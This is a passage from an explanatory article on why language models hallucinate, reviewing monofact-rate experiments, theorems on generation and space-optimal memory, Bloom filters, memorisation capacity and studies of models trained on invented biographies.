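Hallucination hardly followed the monofact rate when copies were spread more evenly across statements, using Gaussian and Poisson distributions. With these distributions, Miao and Kearns could only produce monofact rates between about 70% and 90%. This narrow range is expected, because if we draw 5,000 times from 20,000 equally common statements, about 78% of the draws will be of statements drawn only once. The narrow range may explain the weak correlation, but only the very unequal distributions, Pareto and Zipf, clearly support the theory.

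As a few statements come to dominate those distributions, monofacts become rarer, and most of the word pairs the model counts come from the same few statements. That concentration of word pairs would reduce false combinations in a word-pair model even if monofacts had no influence.

The monofact rate can change while the missing mass stays the same. If we add one more copy of everything in a finished training sample, the monofact rate falls to zero, but the word-pair model generates exactly the same text as before because uniform repetition leaves its proportions unchanged. The missing mass doesn't change either, since copying a sample adds no facts to it. Good-Turing only works if each repeat is a separate random draw. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text that developers routinely carry out before training, also breaks this condition. It can raise the monofact rate of a data set to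 100% without removing any facts.

Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that follow-up work by Miao and Kearns "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. The film results fit the theory, but they don't show that repeating a model's monofacts would make it fabricate less.

### Repeating six per cent of the examples

Miao and Kearns tested artificial repetition separately. They gave some of the sample's statements one extra count in the trained model, starting with 312 of the 5,000 (about 6%) and increasing to all of them. The sample itself didn't change, so they treated the monofact rate as constant.

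Miscalibration jumped after the first 312 and stayed high, then returned to its starting level as the repeated part approached the whole sample. Hallucination moved in the opposite direction, falling by up to half in the samples with the most monofacts. Given these results, one sentence in the methods of the *PNAS* version, which describes hallucination as rising at first when more statements are repeated, must be a mistake. A small calculation with the four sentences about Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev also gives a fall. One extra copy of Ana's sentence raises the share of true output from 25% to 28%, and an extra copy of all four brings it back to 25%.

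The size of the fall is harder to explain. Adding one extra copy of each of 312 statements raises the total from 5,000 to 5,312, so the added counts make up just under 6% of it. The model makes six draws for each statement it generates, and each draw has about a 6% chance of using an added count. At least 65% of its statements would come entirely from the original counts. If those were false about as often as before, the hallucination rate could fall by about a third at most, even if every other statement were true.

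The pseudocode in the preprint suggests a possible explanation for the sudden jump in miscalibration. Miao and Kearns describe the stored numbers as counts in the routine that adds 1 for each repeated statement, but as probabilities in the routine that rescales them afterwards. The probabilities of all the opening actors add up to 1, so if the program added 1 to a probability each time, the 312 chosen statements would end up with 312/313 of the openings, or 99.7%. The model would then produce little except those statements and combinations of their parts. Repeating the whole sample returns the model to its starting point under either reading, so that result doesn't settle which one is right. If the program did add 1 to probabilities, the experiment gave 6% of the examples hundreds of times their usual weight.

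### Neural networks get mixed results

Unlike a word-pair model, a neural network can learn which year belongs to which film. For the *PNAS* version, Miao and Kearns took two existing networks, Google's T5-small and OpenAI's GPT-2, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on invented biographies instead of film facts.

In T5-small, repeating selected examples late in training reduced hallucination by about 40%. In GPT-2, repetition early in training reduced it by 8 to 10%, but late repetition increased it. The paper recommends reinforcing a small, targeted set of examples in the final stage of fine-tuning, which fits the T5-small result but not the GPT-2 result.

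The increase in GPT-2 doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala. Their theorem sets a minimum hallucination rate, and miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can stay above it. A model can be badly calibrated because it recites its training text or because it assigns high probability to false statements. Miao and Kearns often write as though miscalibration itself reduced hallucination, but the theory doesn't show this. Results from two networks that responded in opposite ways to late repetition are also too little evidence to base a training method on.

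In another experiment in the preprint, Miao and Kearns gave Google's Gemini a prompt containing more than 1,000 invented statements and varied how often each was repeated. Each statement described a discussion of a secret message found in an obscure cave and ended with a random string of 16 bytes. Over 100 rounds for each setting, hallucination rose with the monofact rate when repetition followed a Pareto distribution. There was no relationship with a Gaussian distribution, though the monofact rates again ranged only from 70% to 90%.

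Nobody could guess a random 16-byte string, so Gemini could only produce a true statement by copying one from the prompt. The hallucination rate in this experiment is therefore the share of outputs that weren't copies. A model very plausibly copies more when its prompt repeats the same few statements many times, but we can infer little from that about how reliable its knowledge is.

### Fewer falsehoods or fewer subjects?

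Similarly, the film models can only produce words from their training text, so they can never name a film that isn't in it. Almost every true statement they generate must be one they were trained on. A model's hallucination rate can fall because it combines the parts of each film's description more accurately or because it generates statements about fewer films. Measuring the rate in free generation doesn't show which of these happened.

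For the word-pair models, the second explanation accounts for most of the fall in the hallucination rate, as it did when Ana's sentence appeared ten times. Extra counts for one film make the model more likely to put that film's year after its genre in every statement, including those about other films. Miao and Kearns acknowledge a similar risk, that a model might become predisposed to generate the repeated facts. They compare it to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's assistant that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one feature inside the network. In a word-pair model, this predisposition is how repetition reduces the hallucination rate, rather than a side effect.

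The result for T5-small could reflect more than this, because a network can store a whole biography and recall it correctly. A test would need to prompt the model for the biographies that Miao and Kearns didn't repeat, and count how many different people it describes when generating freely. If recall held steady and the number of people didn't fall, repetition would have made the model more accurate.

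### The proved trade-off

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan study a more abstract version of the tension between saying only valid things and saying all of them. In their game, an adversary picks a language, meaning any set of strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After some finite number of them, the generator must produce only new strings that belong to the language. They prove that a generator can do this for any countable list of candidates, but their method avoids invalid strings by continually narrowing its range of output.

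An example shows why narrowing helps. Suppose a generator is given that the language contains every even number, and either all odd numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. It has been shown several even numbers and the odd numbers up to 7. If it outputs only new even numbers, it will never make a mistake, but it will miss every odd number it hasn't been shown if the language includes them all. To cover everything, it would have to output 9 at some point, which may be wrong. The same risk applies to the next odd number, however many the adversary reveals.

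In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) proved that this conflict is general when the examples are random draws, as they are in training. For a wide range of candidate lists, no generator can both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language. One that generalises beyond its examples will either hallucinate or suffer mode collapse, which means producing only a small part of what it should. They also found that giving the generator negative examples removes the conflict. If it is told that 9 is not in the language, for example, it can rule out the language of all odd numbers. They suggest that feedback given to assistants after their main training could play this role.

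Later work has measured how much breadth a generator must give up. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) defines breadth as a density, roughly the share of the language that the output covers. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies generators that may make errors at a fixed rate. For every such rate, a generator can handle some lists of candidates at that rate but not at any lower one, and the same is true for combinations of error rate and density. Researchers do not yet know when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more errors.

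These theorems concern infinite languages and what happens in the long run, so they don't apply directly to 20,000 film statements. For arbitrary facts, a simpler calculation suggests that fabrication adds almost no breadth. Suppose a model puts 40% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen, and guesses evenly among 365 dates. About 0.1% of its output will be correct guesses, and nearly 40% will be wrong ones. A model that recites what it knows and declines the rest gives up that 0.1% and avoids all the errors.

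Unlike with film facts, a generator that has learned American spelling patterns can produce real names it was never trained on, as microgpt probably did with "kamon". It could not do this if it only repeated its training text. Breadth and validity conflict most when the training text gives some guidance about what else is valid, but not enough to be sure.

A model that recites its training text still covers everything in it, in the same proportions. A word-pair model trained with a few films heavily repeated covers less, and it still gets the other films wrong when they come up. Reciting requires storing each statement as a whole, which a word-pair model cannot do however often the statements are repeated. A transformer, the type of network used in microgpt and ChatGPT, can do it until it runs out of capacity.

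## Very small transformers made to remember random strings

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask why a language model that is short of memory makes things up when it could forget some of its training facts and decline to answer questions about them. They prove a theorem about the best use of limited memory and test it on transformers with as few as 8,767 parameters, about twice as many as microgpt has.

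The monofact bound is about facts that the training sample missed. Guo and Li remove that source of error by assuming that training covers every true fact and that everything else is false. A well-trained model with enough memory would then make no mistakes.

### Bloom filters

Guo and Li treat factual knowledge as a membership test, in which a program has to decide whether an item belongs to a set. Suppose a club issues 1,000 membership cards with random eight-digit numbers, and a program has to recognise the valid numbers. These stand for facts, and the other roughly 100 million eight-digit numbers stand for plausible falsehoods. Even with perfect compression, storing the list exactly takes about 18 bits per card, so a program with less memory can only store an approximation.

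In 1970 Burton Bloom described the method now called a Bloom filter. It starts with a row of bits, all set to 0. To add a card, the program applies several hash functions to the card's number. Each is a fixed rule that turns any input into a seemingly random position in the row. If card 20713364 gives positions 4, 9 and 15, the program sets those three bits to 1.

To check a number, the program works out its positions and looks at the bits there. If any of them is 0, the number can't be on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, either the number is valid or other cards set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never rejects a valid card, but it sometimes accepts an invalid one. Fewer than 10 bits per card keep false acceptances to 1%, however long the card numbers are. The theoretical minimum for a filter that accepts every valid card is log₂(1/0.01),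 or about 6.6 bits per card.

Bloom intended his filter for uses where a false acceptance does little harm. In one of his examples, a hyphenation program kept the patterns for irregular words on a slow disk and used the filter to decide when to look there. A false acceptance only made the program read the disk unnecessarily. A language model that answers from memory has no outside record to check. Guo and Li's theory fits the finding that models hallucinate less when they can consult documents, since memory is then no longer the limit.

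### The same confidence for facts and some falsehoods

A Bloom filter returns only yes or no, but a language model can assign degrees of confidence. In Guo and Li's theorem, the model gives each candidate statement a confidence x between 0 and 1. The loss is −ln x if the statement is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it isn't.

They prove that when facts are very rare among the candidates, there is only one way to reach given average losses with the least memory. The model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most non-facts a confidence of zero, and the rest exactly the same confidence as the facts. The share of non-facts in this last group is

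q = 2^(−bits of memory per fact)

A birthday example shows roughly where the formula comes from. Remembering one bit about a birthday, such as which half of the year it falls in, halves the list of possible dates. Two bits leave about 91 dates, and five bits leave about 11. The right date is still on the list, but nothing in memory distinguishes it from the others.

Guo and Li also construct a filter that reaches this minimum, and a simplified version of it shows how false acceptances arise. A hash function turns every candidate into a long string of bits. The program searches for a set of positions at which every fact's string has an even number of 1s. Such a set always exists if the strings are slightly longer than the number of facts, so storing it takes about one bit per fact. A non-fact passes this test half the time by chance. Storing a second set takes another bit per fact and lowers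 the false acceptance rate to 25%.

Under the theorem, the best strategy gives the facts and some false statements the same confidence, instead of giving doubtful statements a middling confidence. A user therefore cannot remove most falsehoods by accepting only statements above some threshold, because any threshold accepts or rejects the whole group, depending on whether it is below or above the shared confidence. Separating the more likely statements in the group from the less likely ones would take extra memory, and the model can lower its loss further by using that memory to rule out some candidates altogether.

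The high confidence depends on the mix of facts and non-facts in training. If training gives the two equal weight, the loss is lowest when the shared confidence is 1/(1 + q). With 2 bits per fact, q is 25% and the confidence is 80%. In a batch of 100 facts and 100 non-facts, the model can't tell the 100 facts from 25 of the non-facts, so each of those 125 has an 80% chance of being a fact. The same confidence would be far too high at the club door if people typed in numbers at random, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on its training mix.

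### A quarter of what?

For the club, the formula gives these results:

| Memory per card | Share of invalid numbers accepted (q) | Invalid numbers accepted | Share of all accepted numbers that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | 25 million | 99.996% |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 3.1 million | 99.97% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 98,000 | 99.0% |

q is the share of all possible false statements that the model accepts, whereas the hallucination rate in the film experiments is a share of the sentences the model generates. The last column shows how much this matters. With 10 bits per card, the program wrongly accepts only one invalid number in 1,024, but a model that generated card numbers by picking uniformly at random from those it accepts would be wrong 99% of the time.

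Generated output could also be much better than you would expect from q. With 10 bits per card, a model could store more than half of the cards exactly and output only those. It would never generate an invalid number, but it would not recognise the other cards.

### Forgetting as an alternative

Forgetting a fact completely is never worthwhile, because the loss on it grows without limit as the model's confidence in it approaches zero. This property of the loss function is the only reason the theorem rules out storing half the cards and forgetting the rest, which otherwise looks like a sensible use of memory.

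Guo and Li also analyse yes-or-no answers, where a forgotten fact counts as just one error. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a simple lower limit for this case. If a model has b bits per fact and accepts a share r of the facts, then

share of non-facts accepted ≥ 2^(−(b + h(r))/r)

where h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r), which is never more than 1 bit. With 2 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact must accept at least 25% of non-facts. If it accepts 90% of the facts, the limit falls to 15%, and if it accepts half of them, to 1.6%.

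A model could thus cut its false acceptances from a quarter of non-facts to about a sixteenth by forgetting half the facts it was taught. It would have to do this during training, when it can still store fewer facts and use more memory for each. Once a model has given all facts and a quarter of non-facts the same confidence, the best option is to reject half of that group at random. This also loses half the facts, but the model still accepts 12.5% of non-facts.

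For anyone who prefers no answer to a false one, forgetting is clearly better. The theorem therefore attributes invention to the loss function, which the paper's title leaves out, as well as to the lack of memory. Forgetting doesn't solve the problem completely, though. Guo and Li prove that as the number of candidates grows without limit, a model with limited memory can avoid all false acceptances only by rejecting everything. For a finite set such as the club's card numbers, avoiding them is difficult but possible.

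### Training on 15,145 strings

For their main experiment, Guo and Li generated 15,145 strings of 15 random letters and called them facts. They trained two-layer transformers of three sizes, with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, or 0.58, 1 and 2.2 parameters per fact. Each network took in a string and output a single number, its confidence that the string was one of the facts. Every training step used all the facts and an equal number of newly drawn random strings as non-facts. Training lasted 30,000 steps, so each network processed every fact 30,000 times.

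If these networks stored 2 bits per parameter, they would have about 1.2, 2 and 4.4 bits per fact. According to the formula, they would then accept about 45%, 25% and 5% of non-facts.

Guo and Li tested each trained network on 200,000 non-facts. Many received a confidence near zero, but a visible group received the same high confidence as the facts. This overlap appeared at all three sizes and was clearest when the facts' own scores were close together. The scores didn't form the two sharp groups that the theorem predicts, and they spread out most when training gave little weight to the facts. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's design.

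They also measured how much information the networks' scores carried about which strings were facts, and compared it with the minimum that the theorem allows for the same losses. The scores carried about 12% more than the minimum. In one run with equal weights, for example, the scores carried 1.81 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61. A two-layer transformer trained in the usual way therefore comes quite close to the theoretical optimum, which makes it plausible that larger networks behave similarly.

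To raise recall, Guo and Li increased the weight of facts in the loss. The networks then gave higher confidence to facts, but also to more non-facts. When facts counted four times as much as non-facts, the minimum information fell from 1.61 to 1.31 bits per fact. According to the formula, this raises false acceptances from 33% to 40%. Besides trading one type of error for another, the extra weight reduced the total information the network stored. Guo and Li therefore suggest that training should emphasise rejecting non-facts.

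The paper is inconsistent about how many candidates there were. There are 26¹⁵ strings of 15 letters, or about 1.7 × 10²¹, but according to an appendix, facts made up about 0.3% of the candidates in the main runs, which would mean only about 5 million candidates. The networks would then have trained on each false string about 90 times, whereas with 26¹⁵ strings, almost none would have been repeated. Facts are rare either way, so the theorem should still apply. When Guo and Li raised the share of facts to 3%, the overhead stayed at 12% with equal weights. When facts made up 30%, the overhead rose to 40%, though the overlap remained.

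The training data for these networks contained no monofacts, and training repeated every fact far more often than in the film and name experiments. Repetition can help a network use its capacity, but it can't increase that capacity. These networks still accepted false strings because they had too few parameters to store the true ones.

### Random IDs and real ISBNs

Guo and Li then tried a pretrained language model, Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They left these parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters to recognise 10,000 numbers. The numbers were random 13-digit IDs in one version of the task and real ISBNs, which identify books, in the other. They made each false ISBN from the first four digits of a real one, eight random digits and the correct check digit.

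In all twelve runs, the scores carried 14 to 22% more information than the theorem's minimum. The models again gave many false numbers the same high confidence as true ones. In one of the ISBN runs, the scores carried 3.44 bits per number. Even a perfect filter with that much memory would accept about 9% of false ISBNs.

The model came no closer to the minimum with real ISBNs than with random IDs, although it might have learned something about how publishers' numbers work from its earlier training. That training mostly made it learn the task faster. The false ISBNs began with realistic digits, so the model couldn't identify them by the most obvious pattern, the opening digits.

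These percentages measure how efficiently a model arranged its scores, not how much of its memory it used. The minimum depends on the losses the model actually reached, so a model can be close to it while remembering very little. The add-ons stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with close to 2 in the networks trained from scratch.

### Recognising facts and writing sentences

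These models only sorted strings into true and false, and a model that does this badly would not necessarily write false sentences. Guo and Li cite an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which Pan and colleagues trained text generators on 400,000 invented profiles. A model with 7.2 million parameters wrote grammatical but false profiles of almost all the people who appeared only four times, instead of producing nothing. The theory predicts this kind of error, but a generator trained only on complete profiles also has no examples of producing nothing to learn from.

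Guo and Li's networks also trained on as many false strings as true ones at every step, whereas an ordinary language model trains mostly on text that people wrote as true, with few statements marked as false. The false strings should have helped, because Kalavasis and colleagues proved that negative examples remove the conflict between avoiding falsehoods and covering a whole language. But their proof was for generators with no memory limit, and Guo and Li's results suggest that negative examples aren't enough when memory is limited.

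Like the monofact bound, the theory assumes that all facts are arbitrary. Real knowledge also includes facts that follow from others. For example, a person's birthday is arbitrary, but their age follows from the birthday and today's date. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to cover both kinds of fact by dividing what a model learns from its data into three parts: general rules, arbitrary facts, and information about which examples were in the training set. All three take up the same limited memory, so a model that uses much of it for rules has less left for arbitrary facts, even if it is not overfitted at all.

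In Guo and Li's experiments on relations, adding facts that follow from rules didn't necessarily make a model better at telling arbitrary facts from falsehoods. More complex rules could increase the capacity the model needed, and larger models had less trouble with this. They add that training tends to favour rules, because a pattern that appears everywhere lowers the loss more than a fact that appears a few times. A model with billions of parameters might therefore have very little memory for rare, arbitrary facts.

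### How many bits a parameter holds

To apply the formula to ordinary language models, we need to know how much they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on randomly generated facts about invented people, so they knew how many bits of information the facts contained. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum it must have stored. Models of many sizes and designs had stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. One epoch can include many exposures to the same fact, because the data can repeat it in different words.

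These figures suggest how repetition could reduce fabrication in a neural network. A model with five parameters per fact, used for nothing else, would store about 5 bits per fact after 100 exposures, and the formula gives a false acceptance rate of 3%. After 1,000 exposures it would store 10 bits per fact, and the rate would fall to 0.1%. Unlike the word-pair model trained on repeated film facts, this network would improve without covering fewer subjects.

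By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. One likely reason such a model still hallucinates about things Wikipedia contains is that most of its training text is of little use. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the amount of useful knowledge stored after 100 exposures fell to a twentieth. The model with five parameters per fact would then have only a quarter of a bit per fact, and the formula gives a false acceptance rate of 84%.

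More repetition offset most of the damage. After 1,000 exposures alongside junk, models stored about three-quarters as much useful knowledge as they did after 100 exposures without it. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage cut the loss after 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a website's name at the top of a page, which a model can learn to associate with reliable information without anyone telling it which sites to trust.

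Morris and colleagues measured a higher capacity in models trained on sequences of 64 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each sequence contained 704 bits. To find out how much a model had memorised, they calculated how many bits were still needed to encode the sequences using its predictions, and subtracted this from the total. As they added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or around 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision wasn't used for storage.

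Estimates of how much a model can memorise differ between set-ups. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained to memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from their factual knowledge, uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

These differences in capacity greatly affect fabrication because q depends exponentially on memory. With three parameters per fact, q is 20% at a capacity of 0.78 bits per parameter and less than 0.1% at 3.6 bits. The formula is therefore better for showing how fabrication changes with memory than for predicting a particular model's rate.

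### Storing examples or patterns

Limited capacity can also be useful. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text instead of random tokens, the models memorised passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. Loss on held-out text rose as the training set approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the set exceeded it. This is a form of double descent, in which performance on new examples improves, worsens and then improves again as the model or data set grows. Morris and colleagues suggest that models start to generalise because they can't store every passage separately and have to share information between them.

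The same sharing could explain the false acceptances in Guo and Li's networks. A model that stores English passages together learns their common grammar and vocabulary, which also apply to new text. Random strings have nothing useful in common, so whatever the network stores about them also fits many false strings. Xu and colleagues call hallucination in this setting "unwanted generalization".

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied much simpler networks as they shifted from memorizing examples to learning patterns. They trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct the original list. They call the numbers in the list features, and about ten were non-zero in each example. Because each compressed version was just two numbers, they could plot it as a point on a plane.

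With few training examples, the network stored each one separately, spacing them evenly around a circle, and the individual features formed no clear pattern. With about 5,000 examples or more, it arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the others. It could then reconstruct those five features in examples it had never seen. The loss on new examples peaked at intermediate numbers of training examples, between these two solutions.

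Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same sequence, though his networks needed about 20,000 examples before they learned general features. To test why this change happens, he strengthened the training penalty on large parameters. This made no difference, although it should have made the change happen sooner if the network were running out of room for more examples, as Morris and colleagues' explanation would suggest. The networks began to learn general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data. This pattern was less clear in networks with more than two compressed numbers, so it may not be the whole explanation. A language model may need both a full memory and enough examples of each pattern before it generalises.

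Jermyn then repeated some of the examples. Two or three copies of an example changed nothing, but when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it and dropped one of the five general features. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and learned no general features. If language models do the same, repeating some of the training text could make them lose general patterns as they memorise the repeated text. This would fit the rise in held-out loss that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured when they repeated a small part of the training data.

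## Models trained on invented biographies

Guo and Li's networks could only accept or reject a string. To study how a model comes to write a false fact about a person, researchers train text generators on biographies of invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li, who also used invented people to measure capacity, described the method in 2023. Their program creates 100,000 people with unique names and gives each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a city of work that depends on the employer. It then writes six sentences about each person, choosing from about 50 templates for each sentence. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta.

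If a model trained on web text can state where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography or from a quiz that asked the same question. The researchers control every sentence that mentions an invented person such as Anya Briar Forger, so they can tell which kind of text the model learned from.

### Reciting a biography without knowing its facts

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies alone, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, a model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters that processed each biography 1,350 times also failed.

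Repeating the facts in different words worked far better. When each person had five biographies, with varied wording and the sentences in random order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the network's internal state partway through a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier for employer was right only about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the word just before the employer's name. The network had learned which company follows a particular date, city, university and major, so Anya's name alone retrieved almost nothing. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict nearly all six attributes as soon as the person's name was complete.

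A model can therefore memorise a true sentence and still give a false answer to a question about it. Hron and colleagues don't include this among their three kinds of error, because they treat a fact as either memorised or not.

### The score of a model that knows nobody

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to track a model's knowledge throughout training. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on text describing 64,000 people with six attributes each: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Every sentence gives the person's name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics". They could therefore test prompted recall at any point in training by having the model predict the last word, without teaching it to answer questions.

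Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, and five were set aside for each person so that the test sentences were always new to the model. Training ran for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, so each person appeared about 32 times. With the 20 remaining templates for each sentence and the order shuffled, each person had about 46 billion possible biographies, so the facts repeated during training but whole texts almost never did.

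A model that had learned the possible values, but nothing about any individual, would do best to spread its probability evenly over them. There are 200 universities, 800 cities, 100 majors, 500 companies and about 74,000 dates. The model's loss on a university would be ln 200, or 5.3 nats. Its average loss over the six attributes would be about 6.8 nats, which is the entropy of the attribute values. Zucchet and colleagues call this the "no knowledge" baseline, and a model can get below it only by learning facts about particular people.

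The six facts about each person amount to about 59 bits, or 3.8 million bits in total. That is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter, so errors here are unlikely to come from a lack of storage, which caused the false acceptances in Guo and Li's networks.

### Three phases of learning

In a very short first phase, the model learned which values each attribute can take, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long second phase. During this plateau, the model could complete a sentence about James Frida Zhu's degree with a real subject, but the subject it chose had nothing to do with him. The word-pair model trained on Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev never gets past this stage. In the third phase, the loss fell below the baseline as the model learned about individuals.

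The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared in larger models, with different training settings, and in a recurrent network without attention.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had already proved that a much simpler transformer goes through such a stage. Their model has a single attention layer in a simplified, linear form, and each word's representation doesn't overlap with any other. Each training example contains a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital", mixed in with irrelevant words and followed by the answer. If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns to answer from the relation alone, so when asked for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country. It eventually learns every fact.

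The model probably learns the relation before the subject because each relation is more common than each subject. With four relations and 1,000 subjects, each relation appears in a quarter of the examples and each subject in one in 1,000, so the links between relations and answers grow faster.

In an experiment with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation, the loss levelled off at ln 8, or 2.1 nats, before falling to zero. With four relations and eight answers, the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, so this plateau seems to be more common than the proof guarantees. It also appeared in a model with standard attention.

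### Borrowed attention patterns

To recall a fact, a transformer has to combine the parts of a name, look up what it has stored about that name, and pass the relevant attribute to the point where it makes the prediction. Attention handles the first and last steps. The lookup happens mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the attention part forms during the plateau. Until it does, the correction for a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name, so the model learns little about the person.

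They tested this by training a reference model and saving copies of it along the way. They then trained a second model from the same starting parameters. At every step, they replaced its attention patterns with those that one of the saved copies produced on the same text. When the copy came from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Copies from later in the plateau helped more than earlier ones.

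Copies from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than an untrained one. At those steps the model attended more to the words indicating the type of attribute than to the name. This is enough for answering from the type of attribute, but it hinders learning about individuals. Attention to names then rose throughout the plateau.

The swap is strong evidence because the researchers changed the attention patterns and measured the effect on learning. They acknowledge that their measurements of where attention goes are only correlational.

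### Overconfidence about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, when the model began to learn about the people in its training text, its loss on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge baseline.

The training text has no information about where a stranger studied, so a loss above the baseline means the model is more confident than it should be. If it puts 90% of its probability on one university and spreads the rest over the other 199, it will still be right about one time in 200, the same as with an even guess, but its average loss will rise from 5.3 to 7.6 nats.

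The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had trained on. On average, it gave its top choice a lower probability and spread the rest more widely. The researchers conclude that hallucinations can be detected "to some extent". But they compared group averages, so it is unclear how reliably one could judge a single answer. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it relied on a single training run.

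The finding concerns the model's confidence rather than the number of false answers. If asked for universities during the plateau, the model would have been wrong for 199 of every 200 people, whether or not they were in its training text, but a user who could see the probabilities would at least have known that it was guessing. With further training, it was right about more and more of the people it had seen and as wrong as before about everyone else. Nichani and colleagues call the plateau a "hallucination" stage because they use the word for any false answer. Zucchet and colleagues use it for false answers with unjustifiably high probabilities, so they say that hallucinations begin when the plateau ends. Knowledge and hallucinations appear together only in this second sense.

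### How a stranger gets an answer

Nichani and colleagues treat a transformer's stored facts as an associative memory, which helps explain why confidence also rises for people who weren't in the training data. Each name is represented as a list of numbers, and the more similar two lists are, the more the names overlap. To score a city for someone, the memory adds up the overlaps between that person's name and every name stored with that city, then multiplies the total by the strength of the stored links. The model then converts the scores into probabilities.

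Take the four people from the first corpus. Suppose Ana's name has an overlap of 1 with itself and 0.1 with each of the other three. Eve, who isn't in the corpus, has an overlap of 0.6 with Ana and 0.1 with the rest. As training strengthens the links, the probability of "Rome" rises for both women:

| Strength of the links | "Rome" for Ana | "Rome" for Eve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
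| 5 | 97% | 80% |

No step in this calculation checks whether the name is in the memory. As soon as the mechanism can retrieve Ana's city, it also returns a city for Eve, with somewhat lower confidence.

The numbers are made up, but the strangers in the experiment did resemble the people in the training text. Both groups' names came from the same lists of 900 first names and 1,000 surnames, so each stranger shared a first name with about 71 of the training people and a surname with 64. Zucchet and colleagues didn't test whether those people's facts turned up in the answers, and they leave the question of which training people influence the answers to future work.

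A network could in principle learn to return to an even spread of probabilities when a name is unfamiliar, as some large assistants learn to recognise names they know. Nothing in this model's training encouraged that, because the text contained no unanswerable questions and every name appeared repeatedly.

Whether the model was overfitted depends on whether a "new example" means a new sentence or a new person. The model improved on new sentences about people in its training data, so it hadn't just memorised text. But as its loss on those people fell, its loss on new people rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

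### When some people appear more often

Zucchet and colleagues then made some people more common than others. They ranked the population and gave the person at rank *i* a share of the biographies proportional to 1/*i*^α. With 64,000 people and 16,000 training steps, this gives roughly the following numbers of biographies:

| α | Most common person | Rarest person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 23,000 | 10 |
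| 1 | 176,000 | 3 |

The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. When a few people appear often, the model more easily learns that facts belong to names, and the resulting circuit then works for everyone else. Higher values were worse, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on the few people who dominated the text. Unequal repetition also slows the third phase, because the model still has to learn about the rare people, and three biographies give it little to learn from.

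The best approach was to change the mix during training, starting with a small group of people and then training on everyone equally. A model trained this way on 128,000 people reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained only on 83,000 of them learned those almost perfectly, but that amounted to only 63.3% of the full population.

Selective repetition thus taught this network how to store facts about other people as well, which it can't do for a word-pair model. But it reduces false answers only about people in the training text. When the researchers varied the distribution of the training data, the model remained overconfident about people who weren't in it.

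### Teaching the model about new people

Developers often want to add facts to a finished model by fine-tuning it. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The more new people there were, the worse the collapse. The loss on the original people rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline, although the model still got some of their attributes right.

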